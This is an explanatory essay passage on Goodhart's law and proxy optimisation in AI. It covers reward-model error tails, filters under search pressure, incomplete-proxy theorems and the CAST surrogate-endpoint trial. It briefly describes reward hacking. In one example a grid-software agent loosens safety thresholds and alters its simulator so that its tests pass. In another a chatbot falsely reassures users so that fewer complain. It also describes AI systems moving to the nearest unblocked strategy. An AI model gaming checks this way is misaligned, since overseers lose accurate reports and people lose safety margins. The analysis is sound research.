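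KL divergence also has a weakness as a measure of pressure when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a model writes a particular answer once in a million times and the judge wrongly scores it 1,000. Raising the answer's frequency to 1 per cent adds about 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, the average score can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. This is a problem for training methods that rely on a divergence penalty.

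### Benign, weak and strong cases

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful to the goal. They study how closely the measure tracks the goal among the highest-scoring options.

If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, which is on the border between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, the average goal among the accepted options rises as selection gets stricter and then stays level. Once it is level, the score has no correlation with the goal among those options. If the error instead follows a power law, meaning that its density falls as 1/x^β, the average goal rises, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, its level without selection. During the drop, the score and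 the goal are negatively correlated among the accepted options.

The correlation is negative because, under a power law, an error that must be larger to reach the threshold also tends to overshoot it by more. An option with goal value g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a threshold score of m, and options that reach it score m + (m − g)/(β − 2) on average. With β = 3.5 and m = 11, accepted options with a goal value of 0 score 18.3 on average, higher than the 17.7 for better options with a goal value of 1.

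El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning for errors of this kind. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. With a correlation of 0.9, it is risky to keep less than roughly the top half, and with 0.99, less than the top 14 per cent. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By contrast, their formula for normal errors implies that with a correlation of 0.99, the score stays informative until selection keeps only about the best option in 50 billion. A designer who knew only that a harm test had a correlation of 0.99 with human judgement could not tell which of these two limits applied. The warning is also pessimistic. In one of their examples, where the goal follows a power law too, the damage begins only when selection keeps about one option in four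 million.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a *benign* case, in which the score becomes less and less informative at the top while the goal keeps improving, as in the example with normal G and X. They also define the other cases by what happens to the goal.

| Case | What happens as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
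| Benign | The score's correlation with the goal falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | some errors that depend on the goal |

By these definitions, the power-law example is a weak failure, because the average value of the goal ends at 0.5 rather than 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong because the goal falls from its peak. A harm test that becomes useless when optimised leaves people with the harm they would have had anyway, whereas one that fails strongly in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense selects for harm.

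### When the error depends on the goal

A judge model's errors are probably correlated with how harmful an answer is, since an answer written to deceive the reader is both harmful and likely to receive too high a score.

Dependence alone need not cause failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the score is above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

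(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half of m, as in the earlier table. The goal would fall as m rose only if a + c were negative. The score and the goal would then be negatively correlated over all options, which anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary cases could notice. When the score and the goal are jointly normal, their relationship is the same everywhere, so a good record on ordinary cases carries over to extreme ones.

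Selection can have odd effects when a measure's error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues imagine a goal that follows the standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If the same normal error applied to every option, stricter selection would improve the average goal without limit. Removing the error for excellent options prevents this, because high scores then come much more often from middling options with large positive errors than from excellent options. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goal tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the best middling options need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but in either case the average stops improving.

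In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, large errors are more likely for options with a lower goal value. The goal value is never negative and averages 1 across all options. With a shape parameter of 3 and a scale of 1, options that score above 20 have an average goal value of about 0.0025. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal value has no lower limit, and its average falls without limit as the score rises. The error in their case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so a designer who checked the average and variance of a judge's error at each level of harm would find nothing wrong. Only the tail of the error differs, and it is heaviest for the worst options.

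El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less contrived case, in which a recommendation algorithm learns what a user wants from the user's replies, but past recommendations gradually change those replies. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive, not as strong evidence about real recommenders.

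Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in actual reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. When they searched for texts with extreme scores, they reached only about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for Llama's usual output. These light tails suggest, but do not prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of quality, optimising harder would keep improving the answers. In experiments with trained models, it eventually makes them worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors are not independent of quality.

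Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because an unknown error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The theorems do not support so strong a claim. Independent errors never leave the goal below its unselected average, and the proofs of worse outcomes use dependence chosen to produce them. The paper's claim that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do damage is better supported. In the example of the 10-point phrase, a designer who checked 100 random answers would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

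### A filter that is 99.9 per cent accurate

A proxy used as a limit fails in a simpler way, which can be explained without assumptions about tails. Suppose a planner generates N plans at random, a tenth of which are harmful. A filter misses 1 per cent of the harmful plans and never flags a harmless one. It misclassifies 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all plans, so it is 99.9 per cent accurate. The planner carries out whichever passing plan has the highest payoff.

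If a plan's payoff is unrelated to whether it is harmful, the best passing plan is as likely to be harmful as any other passing plan. Of every 1,000 plans, on average 901 pass, of which 900 are harmless and one is harmful. The chance that the planner chooses a harmful plan is therefore 1 in 901, or 0.11 per cent, however many plans it searches.

If every harmful plan has a higher payoff than every harmless one, the planner does harm whenever the N plans include at least one missed harm. Each plan has a 0.001 probability of being a missed harm, so the chance that the planner does harm is 1 − 0.999^N. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which payoffs are normally distributed and harmful plans have a mean payoff one standard deviation higher than harmless ones.

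| Plans searched | Payoff unrelated to harm | Harmful plans pay more on average | Harmful plans always pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11% | about 0.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.11% | about 0.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | about 2% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | about 3% | over 99.99% |

The filter and its accuracy are the same in every cell, but how hard the planner searches and the payoff from harm vary. A planner that carried out the first plan to pass the filter would do harm 0.11 per cent of the time, even if harm always increased the payoff, because it would not compare payoffs.

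Designers therefore need to know whether harm helps achieve the goal. If fraudulent advertisements earned more than honest ones, a system that screened advertisements for fraud and then chose the one with the highest revenue would tend to choose a fraudulent one that the screen had missed. When harm always helps achieve the goal and N is 10,000, keeping the chance of harm at 1 per cent would require a filter that misses only about one harmful plan in 100,000, instead of one in 100. Every tenfold increase in N would require roughly another tenfold reduction in the miss rate.

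### Blocking one harm at a time

Adding the winning harmful plan to the filter may only let another harmful plan win. Among 10,000 plans, the filter misses about ten harmful ones. If they all rank above every harmless plan, the designer has to block all of them before a harmless plan wins. The next 10,000 plans will probably contain about ten new harmful plans that the filter misses.

Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers add a penalty for each misbehaviour they discover, and the AI turns to a new one that needs its own penalty. The replacement tends to be close to the original. For example, suppose the designer of Weld and Etzioni's disk agent forbids it to empty files. A planner that maximises free space could instead cut each file to a single character. If the designer forbids that too, the planner could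 replace the text with one repeated letter and compress the result. This happens because a narrow rule blocks only the original plan, and small changes to a plan that frees a lot of space usually produce another that does too.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example from a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, supply ships that stay away from the battle. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used warships as its tenders, so it had fighting ships in reserve when those at the front were damaged. This prompted a rule change, as did at least one other of the program's strategies.

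Patching can work if few harms were missed and someone reviews each plan before the system carries it out. Arbital says the patching cycle might end safely if the AI kept checking new policies with its users, did not deceive them and let them change its goals, but advises against relying on this. Those conditions are easier to meet for a disk agent with a dozen possible actions than for a system that can write any text. The designer of such a system cannot list the harmful outputs, and reviewers may not recognise a new one.

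## When what is not measured is traded away

A proxy can measure everything it covers without error and still fail, because raising its score may take resources away from something it leaves out. Suppose a program schedules staff at a care home, and its harm test counts only injuries from falls. The home has a fixed number of staff hours. At first the program can prevent falls using idle hours. After that it has to take hours from something else, such as conversation with the residents, and losing those conversations doesn't lower its score. If it controls enough of the home's routine, it may end up keeping people in their chairs all day, while still counting injuries accurately.

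Economists first described this mechanism in human workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that people with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. The paper argues that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, because the number of qualities that matter grows with the combinations of tools, while evaluators add checks roughly one tool at a time. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But the paper takes this growth as an axiom, and for many pairs, checking each tool separately is probably enough.

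The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, described the AI version informally, saying that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

### A model with a limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They describe a state of the world, s, by L features, each of which people want more of. In the care home these might be safety from falls, company and freedom of movement. The model has four parts:

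- The true utility U(s) rises whenever any feature rises.
- The cost C(s) also rises whenever any feature rises, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L of the features and rises with each of those.

The system moves through feasible states and eventually maximises the proxy. The theorem is that if the system settles in a state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there.

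The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but one omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some of the budget, which the system can use to increase a measured feature and so raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum. The argument works whatever weights the proxy gives to the measured features, so better weights would not help.

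Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of features.

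Suppose no feature can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system first uses the spare budget to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, which brings the total to 19.5. It then reduces diversity and well-being to zero to raise revenue and engagement to 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1.

The theorem relies on the assumption that increasing any feature uses resources. The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include the complaint that the "strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work". In the care home, residents who have company may be calmer and fall less often. Company would then reduce the staff time needed to prevent falls, so cutting it would free no hours overall, and a program that counted only falls would have a reason to keep it. The theorem covers harms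 whose prevention competes with the measured goal for the same resources.

### Two features and one budget

Neth reduces the model to two features, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. For a harm test, x could be safety from injury and y freedom from fear. Utility is highest when x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which gives a utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead sets y to 0 and x to log₂ 19, which gives a utility of only about 4.25.

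The table follows a system that starts at (3, 3) and lowers y only when it has to.

| Stage | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The trade gets steadily worse, even though the proxy is as accurate at the last step as at the first. At (4, 2), a small increase in x reduces y by about four times as much, and by the end it reduces y by about 19 times as much.

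If the system starts at (2, 2) instead, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. On the way, the system could pass through (4, 2), where utility is 6, and then lose nearly all of that gain. People who compared only the beginning with the end would miss this loss and conclude that the proxy had worked.

A proxy used as a limit leaves the same gap, because it protects only the feature it measures, and only up to the required level. Suppose a third feature, z, uses 2ᶻ of the same budget, and the designer requires z to be at least 2. A system that maximises x will set z to exactly 2 and y to 0, which lets x reach log₂ 15, or about 3.91.

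### How bad the final state is

The theorem shows where the omitted features end up, but people may still be better off there than before. To show that the result can be bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings utility below the chosen level.

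Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility as low as one likes when some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the two-feature example, suppose y can fall to −10. Maximising the proxy then gives an x of 4.32 and a utility of −5.68, so the system has given up ten more units of y to gain another 0.07 of x.

Leaving out a feature does no damage in some cases where compactness fails. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y raises utility by 1, so the proxy and the true utility reach their maximum in the same state.

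Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee a loss. The example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies it but ends with a gain, because y cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because no utility function with a lower bound satisfies it. Every state is at or above that bound, and the feasible states stretch downwards without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Compactness then fails, although the proxy leads to the same bad state as before.

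### Two conditions on balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it never reaches any of those states if this condition holds. *Actual Balance* requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than the present one. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

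In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2). The best state with y at 0 has a utility of 4.25, which is less than the utility of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the utility of 4 at (2, 2).

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, so neither condition requires anyone to put numbers on harm. This is an advantage because people who could never agree on how many units of fear equal one broken bone may still agree that one situation is worse than another.

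Minimal Balance is hard to deny for harm, unless the test leaves out only trivial things. It would be false if the best possible care home gave its residents no company, no freedom of movement and no relief from fear so that staff could spend all their time preventing falls, but few people would call that the best possible home.

Actual Balance also requires that residents already have some of the unmeasured good, and that no reduction in falls can make up for losing all of it. That is plausible for an ordinary home, but less so in an emergency. If a building is on fire, a rescue team that measures only survival may frighten and humiliate people and still leave them far better off than they were. Whether the condition holds also depends on what the system controls. A program that can shorten conversations by at most five minutes cannot bring company anywhere near zero, so the lowest level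 it can reach may be tolerable.

Both conditions describe where optimisation ends but not how soon it gets there. Neth acknowledges this and notes that a proxy may improve things for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could also change the proxy before it does damage, but Neth doubts that they can usually make the measurements this would require.

### Proxies that respond to everything

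A proxy that responds to every feature can still be catastrophic, meaning that strong enough optimisation takes human value to its lowest possible level. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which this can happen. They also study a finite world in which training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a share β of the states. If no state counts as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee whenever β allows the values to differ in even one state.

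One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that gives the same values to the first three but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one setting, and an agent that maximises it will choose the crash.

This proves that such a proxy exists, but not that training would produce one. Suppose an error replaced one randomly chosen setting with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent would choose the crash only if the error fell on the relevant setting and the new value was above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 per cent. To judge how likely a proxy is to be bad, we need to know how much information about people's values went into it.

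### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate the least information that would be enough. One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This trades away the grid's safety margin for fewer outages and could cause a catastrophic blackout.

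The theory covers only what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, for example by counting injured people. An outcome can be a whole course of events. The theory doesn't cover a rule against lying, which judges an action, or training a model to copy what people do. This leaves out many ways of building an AI system, but not those that could reward an agent for curing cancer when nobody knows how to do it.

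Catastrophe is defined by two reference values:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. An untrained neural network that produces random actions is the usual example.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result when a highly capable agent knows its environment and maximises an objective that contains no such information.

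Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is far below V₀. They place a safety threshold V† between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. The threshold must be at least b = V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an uninformed objective.

Let r* be the true reward function and r̂ the proxy. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits the proxy conveys about the true reward. If a fully capable agent that maximises r̂ is to stay at or above the threshold, then

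I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer must specify the objective before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, an agent working down a list of safe outcomes would have to try about a million to find one it could bring about. The expression in brackets reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome at all.

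Suppose V† is 0.5 and b is 0.01. The bracket is then about 2.3 bits, and with p at one in a million the proxy must convey at least 2.3 million bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible. With p at one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Reducing b raises the requirement much less than reducing p, because b enters through a logarithm. With b at one in a million, the bracket rises only to about 9 bits.

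Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger figures, suggesting that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But an outcome can take terabytes to describe in full and still be easy to recognise as safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, and terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

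The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is harmful learns nothing about any other. Harm clearly doesn't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that a blackout would kill patients in one hospital has a good idea of what it would do in another. Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. In this version, the factor 1/p depends on how attainable a group is.

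They argue that grouping would not help much if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. The result is very different if attainability varies within a group. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. At least one outcome in a group is then attainable 63 per cent of the time, so the factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Reality is probably somewhere between these cases, and until someone measures where, the theorem does not show that a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information.

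### The right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent begins with a set of policies that look equally good to someone with no information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward.

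The theorem is that for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that conveys no more than that and a positive λ at which the agent does better than V₀. It requires only that some of the starting policies may really be better than others. The proxy in the proof is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise cancels out on average, so a slight shift towards higher proxy rewards is also a shift towards better policies.

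The same proxy can be useful or disastrous. Suppose half of the policies are useless, with a true reward and a proxy reward of 0. Nearly all the others are good, with both rewards equal to 1. One policy in a million is a disaster, with a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 3.

| Pressure λ | Good policy | Disaster | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.08% | 0.95 |
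| 5 | 95% | 4% | 0.91 |
| 7 | 29% | 71% | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −1.00 |

In this example, raising λ from 5 to 7 turns a useful system into a dangerous one, and someone who raised it gradually would see good results almost until disaster became likely. The theorem guarantees only that some proxy and some level of pressure work, and Marklund and colleagues choose the proxy to suit the proof, so a designer can't use the theorem to find the safe level of pressure for a proxy already in use.

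### Is an arbitrary goal worse than random behaviour?

The bound on information depends on the gap between V̄ and V₀. Marklund and colleagues assume that this gap exists and support the assumption with an example. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the simplified case they use to explain the proof, they stipulate that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome.

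The example is persuasive for systems that need skill to have any large effect. Almost every random sequence of movements leaves the robot on the floor, so random behaviour leads to only a few outcomes, all harmless. Random characters submitted to a code repository are also harmless, because nobody would accept them. But the assumption looks wrong for a system that already controls something dangerous. A car that steers at random on a motorway will soon crash, while a skilled driver with a pointless goal, such as photographing as many blue signs as possible, would at least have to keep the car on the road.

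The gap also depends on how the agent breaks ties. An objective that gives every outcome the same score contains no information about what people want, and gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy. If the agent then took the first policy on a fixed list, it would be acting without information. Where all uninformed policies are equally good, which is the typical case Marklund and colleagues have in mind, its average result would be V₀. V̄ could then be no lower than V₀, and the gap would disappear. In their model, however, the agent takes the first *outcome distribution* on a fixed list and then finds a policy that produces it, so even an indifferent agent uses its full ability to bring about something arbitrary. Strong but misguided goals are no safer as a result, but a lack of information in the objective is not enough to produce the gap, because the agent must also be pushing towards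 particular outcomes.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), changes both reference values. The upper one, *baseline value*, is now the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent. This fixes the car example, because random steering no longer counts as the safe alternative. The lower one, *orthogonal value*, is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a world that jumps at random from one state to another. An agent is more catastrophic the further it moves the world from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the world below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance between the two values.

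Marklund and colleagues give good reasons to expect the present world to be much better for people than an arbitrary one. People have long been improving the world to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted human needs to conditions on Earth, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. An arbitrary state of the world would have none of these advantages. Actual Balance makes a similar assumption, that the present already contains much of value that no proxy measures. How much of that value an agent would destroy still depends on how much of the world it can change and on whether its goal competes with what people need.

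## When the proxy is a sign of the thing and not its cause

An agent that can change the world can also break the link that makes its proxy track the target. A chatbot's complaint count tracks harm because harmed users complain. With arrows for "causes", the link is:

harm → complaint → complaint count

A company can use the count to learn about harm, but changing the count does not reduce harm, because the count is an effect of harm and not its cause. Likewise, a passing software test is a sign that the code works, not the reason it works.

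### Observing a low count and producing one

Suppose half of a company's chatbots harm 40 in every 1,000 users, the other half harm 8, and a quarter of harmed users complain. The worse chatbots then get 10 complaints per 1,000 users and the better ones get 2, so anyone who sees 2 complaints can correctly infer that the chatbot harms 8 users. If the company then hides the complaint form on one of the worse chatbots, so that only one in 20 harmed users complains, its complaints fall to 2 per 1,000 users but it still harms 40.

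Statisticians write the probability of harm when we observe a count of 2 as P(harm | count = 2), and the probability when somebody sets the count to 2 as P(harm | do(count = 2)). Before anyone changed the form, picking the chatbot with the fewest complaints would have worked well.

Hiding the complaint form may even increase harm. If staff fix the faults that users complain about, complaints also reduce harm by prompting repairs, and hiding the form prevents those repairs.

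Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. An intervention can also act on a step between the harm and the measure. Users complain only if they realise that something went wrong, so a chatbot that wrongly reassures them also lowers the number of complaints, and some of those users will then not seek the help they need.

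In other cases the proxy and the target share a cause:

angry words ← distress → harm

If distressed users swear more and also come to harm more often, swearing is a useful warning sign. Getting users to swear less doesn't relieve their distress. Relieving the distress does reduce harm, but it also makes swearing a weaker proxy. Once all users are about equally calm, the remaining differences in swearing come mostly from habits of speech and no longer indicate who is at risk.

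A proxy can fail in this way even if the original relationship was correctly understood. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be right, but building many windmills will change the wind.

### The arrhythmia trial

Doctors often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for an outcome, such as death, that is slower or more expensive to observe. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

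*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), describes a trial of patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. In the first stage, doctors openly gave them one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find one that worked. Patients went on to the second stage only if their extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 per cent, so the proxy had already improved in everyone the trial later compared. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached the second stage by the end of March 1989.

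The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide that year, after 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of 10 months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
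| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators kept testing moricizine in a second trial, but stopped that early as well. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), more patients died on moricizine than on placebo in the first 14 days of treatment. Over the longer term, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

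Without a placebo group, the drugs might have seemed to save lives by suppressing extra beats. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. But easy suppression was probably a sign of a healthier heart. The first group also had less history of heart failure, although adjusting for this and other known differences narrowed the gap only to about a third.

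The investigators could not explain the extra deaths at the time. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes them to the scarring and poor blood supply that remain after a heart attack. It also objects that later guidelines extended the warning to patients with other heart diseases, for whom there were no relevant data. The objection is fair, since *Preliminary report* had left open whether the result applied to other patients, but it does not affect the result for the patients in the trial.

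### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the proxy, the proxy is positively associated with the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The simplest explanation is that the treatment also affects the outcome directly:

treatment → proxy → outcome
treatment → outcome

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes how a proxy's usefulness depends on the treatment's other effects on the outcome. If a cancer drug has a risk of lethal toxicity unrelated to its effect on the proxy, a bigger improvement in the proxy can still predict a bigger improvement in survival. But if the toxicity increases with the benefit, improving the proxy may not improve survival.

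The paradox can also occur when the second arrow is missing and the treatment works only through the proxy. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give a hypothetical example about heart drugs, taken from an earlier paper by Chen and others. The table shows the example for 1,000 people. For 700 of them, suppressing extra beats makes almost no difference to survival. Of the other 300, nearly all live if their extra beats are suppressed, and all die if not.

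| Group | Beats suppressed, no drug | Beats suppressed, drug | Alive, no drug | Alive, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression hardly matters (700) | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| Survival depends on suppression (300) | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of people with suppressed beats, and suppression raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points on average. Yet 49 more people die, because the drug suppresses beats mainly in people who did not need it and fails to suppress them in some who did. A chatbot that issued many more safety warnings could do harm in the same way if the extra warnings went to users who were already safe and a few users who relied on warnings stopped getting them.

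### What excludes the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

1. Among treated people, and also among untreated people, a better proxy value goes with a better outcome.
2. For every proxy value s, the share of people who score above s is at least as high with treatment as without it.
3. At every proxy value, treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same value.

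These conditions are enough because we can imagine turning the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we give the untreated group the treated group's proxy values, leaving the relationship between proxy and outcome as it was. The first two conditions ensure that this makes outcomes no worse. Then we replace that relationship with the treated group's, and the third condition ensures the same for this step.

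The heart-drug example meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Of the 692 untreated people whose beats are not suppressed, 97 per cent survive. Of the 70 treated people whose beats are not suppressed, only 10 per cent survive, because 63 of them belong to the group that depends on suppression.

These conditions are hard to use as a safeguard. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that they are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that violates them may still be sound. Checking them also requires a study that measured the outcome. A company might establish that they held for last year's chatbot, after investigating how many users it harmed, but have only complaint counts for this year's. The old result applies to the new chatbot only if complaints are still related to harm in the same way.

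Yin and colleagues offer a test that needs less information, for cases where the proxy and the outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. The test rules out the paradox if the proxy's average causal effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold calculated from the untreated group's results and the treated group's proxy values. In the heart-drug example, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the effect is 30, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. The test still requires knowing the causal effect, which a correlation does not provide.

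*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out a less formal check, based on questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Might the treatment harm people directly? Might a third factor explain why the proxy and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the proxy in one group of people while the outcome depends on the proxy in another? Answering these questions takes judgement, but doing so would have directed attention to the right places in both heart examples.

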